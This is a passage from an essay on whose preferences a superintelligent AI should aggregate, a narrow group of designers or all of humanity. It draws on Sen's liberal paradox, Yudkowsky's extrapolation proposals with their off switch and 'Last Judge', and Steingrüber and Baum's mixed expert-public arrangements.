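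The post doesn't recommend a narrow base either. It is mainly concerned with ordinary people who have no special influence over the AI and can't control what it wants to do with them. Suppose everyone except Dave wants him to stop being the kind of person who likes to crack his knuckles, the AI could change him without side effects, and nobody cares about autonomy for its own sake. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while one that gave all people a real say over the goals that concern them would leave him alone. The post concludes that no AI can do both.

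That conclusion depends partly on definitions. An AI that acted only on unanimous wishes would leave Dave alone, and one could reasonably say it was still following the group. Either way, a narrow base wouldn't help Dave unless he was one of the designers.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that giving people a say over their own lives can also make collective preferences inconsistent with only two people. Suppose a vegetarian and a meat-eater have one steak. The vegetarian would most like nobody to eat it, but would rather eat it herself than let him enjoy it. The meat-eater would most like her to eat it and discover what she is missing, then to eat it himself, and would least like to waste it. If people decide for themselves what they eat, nobody eating the steak ranks above her eating it, and him eating it ranks above nobody eating it. But both of them prefer her eating it to him eating it, so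 the three outcomes form a cycle.

### The case for each

A narrow base has advantages. Its members are likely to hold more similar views, so their majorities should conflict less often. A team of five can also require unanimity and still decide many things, which would rarely be possible with eight billion people. If the designers settle on a consistent set of principles, the AI can apply them across cases, and people can predict what it will do.

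A narrow base might also protect people from a cruel majority. Yudkowsky worries that only 20 per cent of people might be kind, even after extrapolation, which he thinks is unlikely but can't rule out. The other 80 per cent could then pass a rule letting anyone do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. If that happened, he would consider extrapolating an idealised human being with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Neither base would consist of the designers, though they would have to define niceness. This worry is separate from the discursive dilemma, since a cruel majority can be consistent.

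A broad base may let individual errors offset one another, but a large sample of people would do that almost as well as everyone. The stronger argument for breadth is fairness, which doesn't depend on accuracy. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if designers knew which moral views were correct, that would justify acting on them. Reasonable people disagree even about whether there are correct answers, so designers don't have that justification. Supporters of democratic methods hope to justify decisions instead by giving those affected a say. Even if the designers' views are consistent, that gives a farmer who loses his livelihood no more reason to accept a decision based on them.

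Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the example of Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Yudkowsky would listen to general advice about what an AI should do, but he would first delete the adviser's own name from it, which would leave nothing of Dennis's advice. The advice "Extrapolate whoever builds the AI" contains no name, but few people would recommend it without knowing who the builders would be.

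Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public would be enough alone. In one of the mixed arrangements they describe, the public identifies the reasons that bear on a decision, and experts add missing ones or veto some. This gives the experts, a narrow group, a lot of power when reasons are connected. If they ruled that *q* had no bearing on livestock farming, the base's two-thirds majority for *p* would be enough to end the practice.

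Yudkowsky would give the designers a smaller role. He admits that handing decisions to humankind is still a decision by the programmers, but he distinguishes steering the AI from stopping it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Before the AI starts to act, the programmers could vote to abandon it, or let a trusted "Last Judge" approve or reject the predicted outcome. Whether to proceed is a single question, so the programmers could settle it by majority vote without contradicting themselves. But a veto favours the status quo, so livestock farming would continue if they used it.
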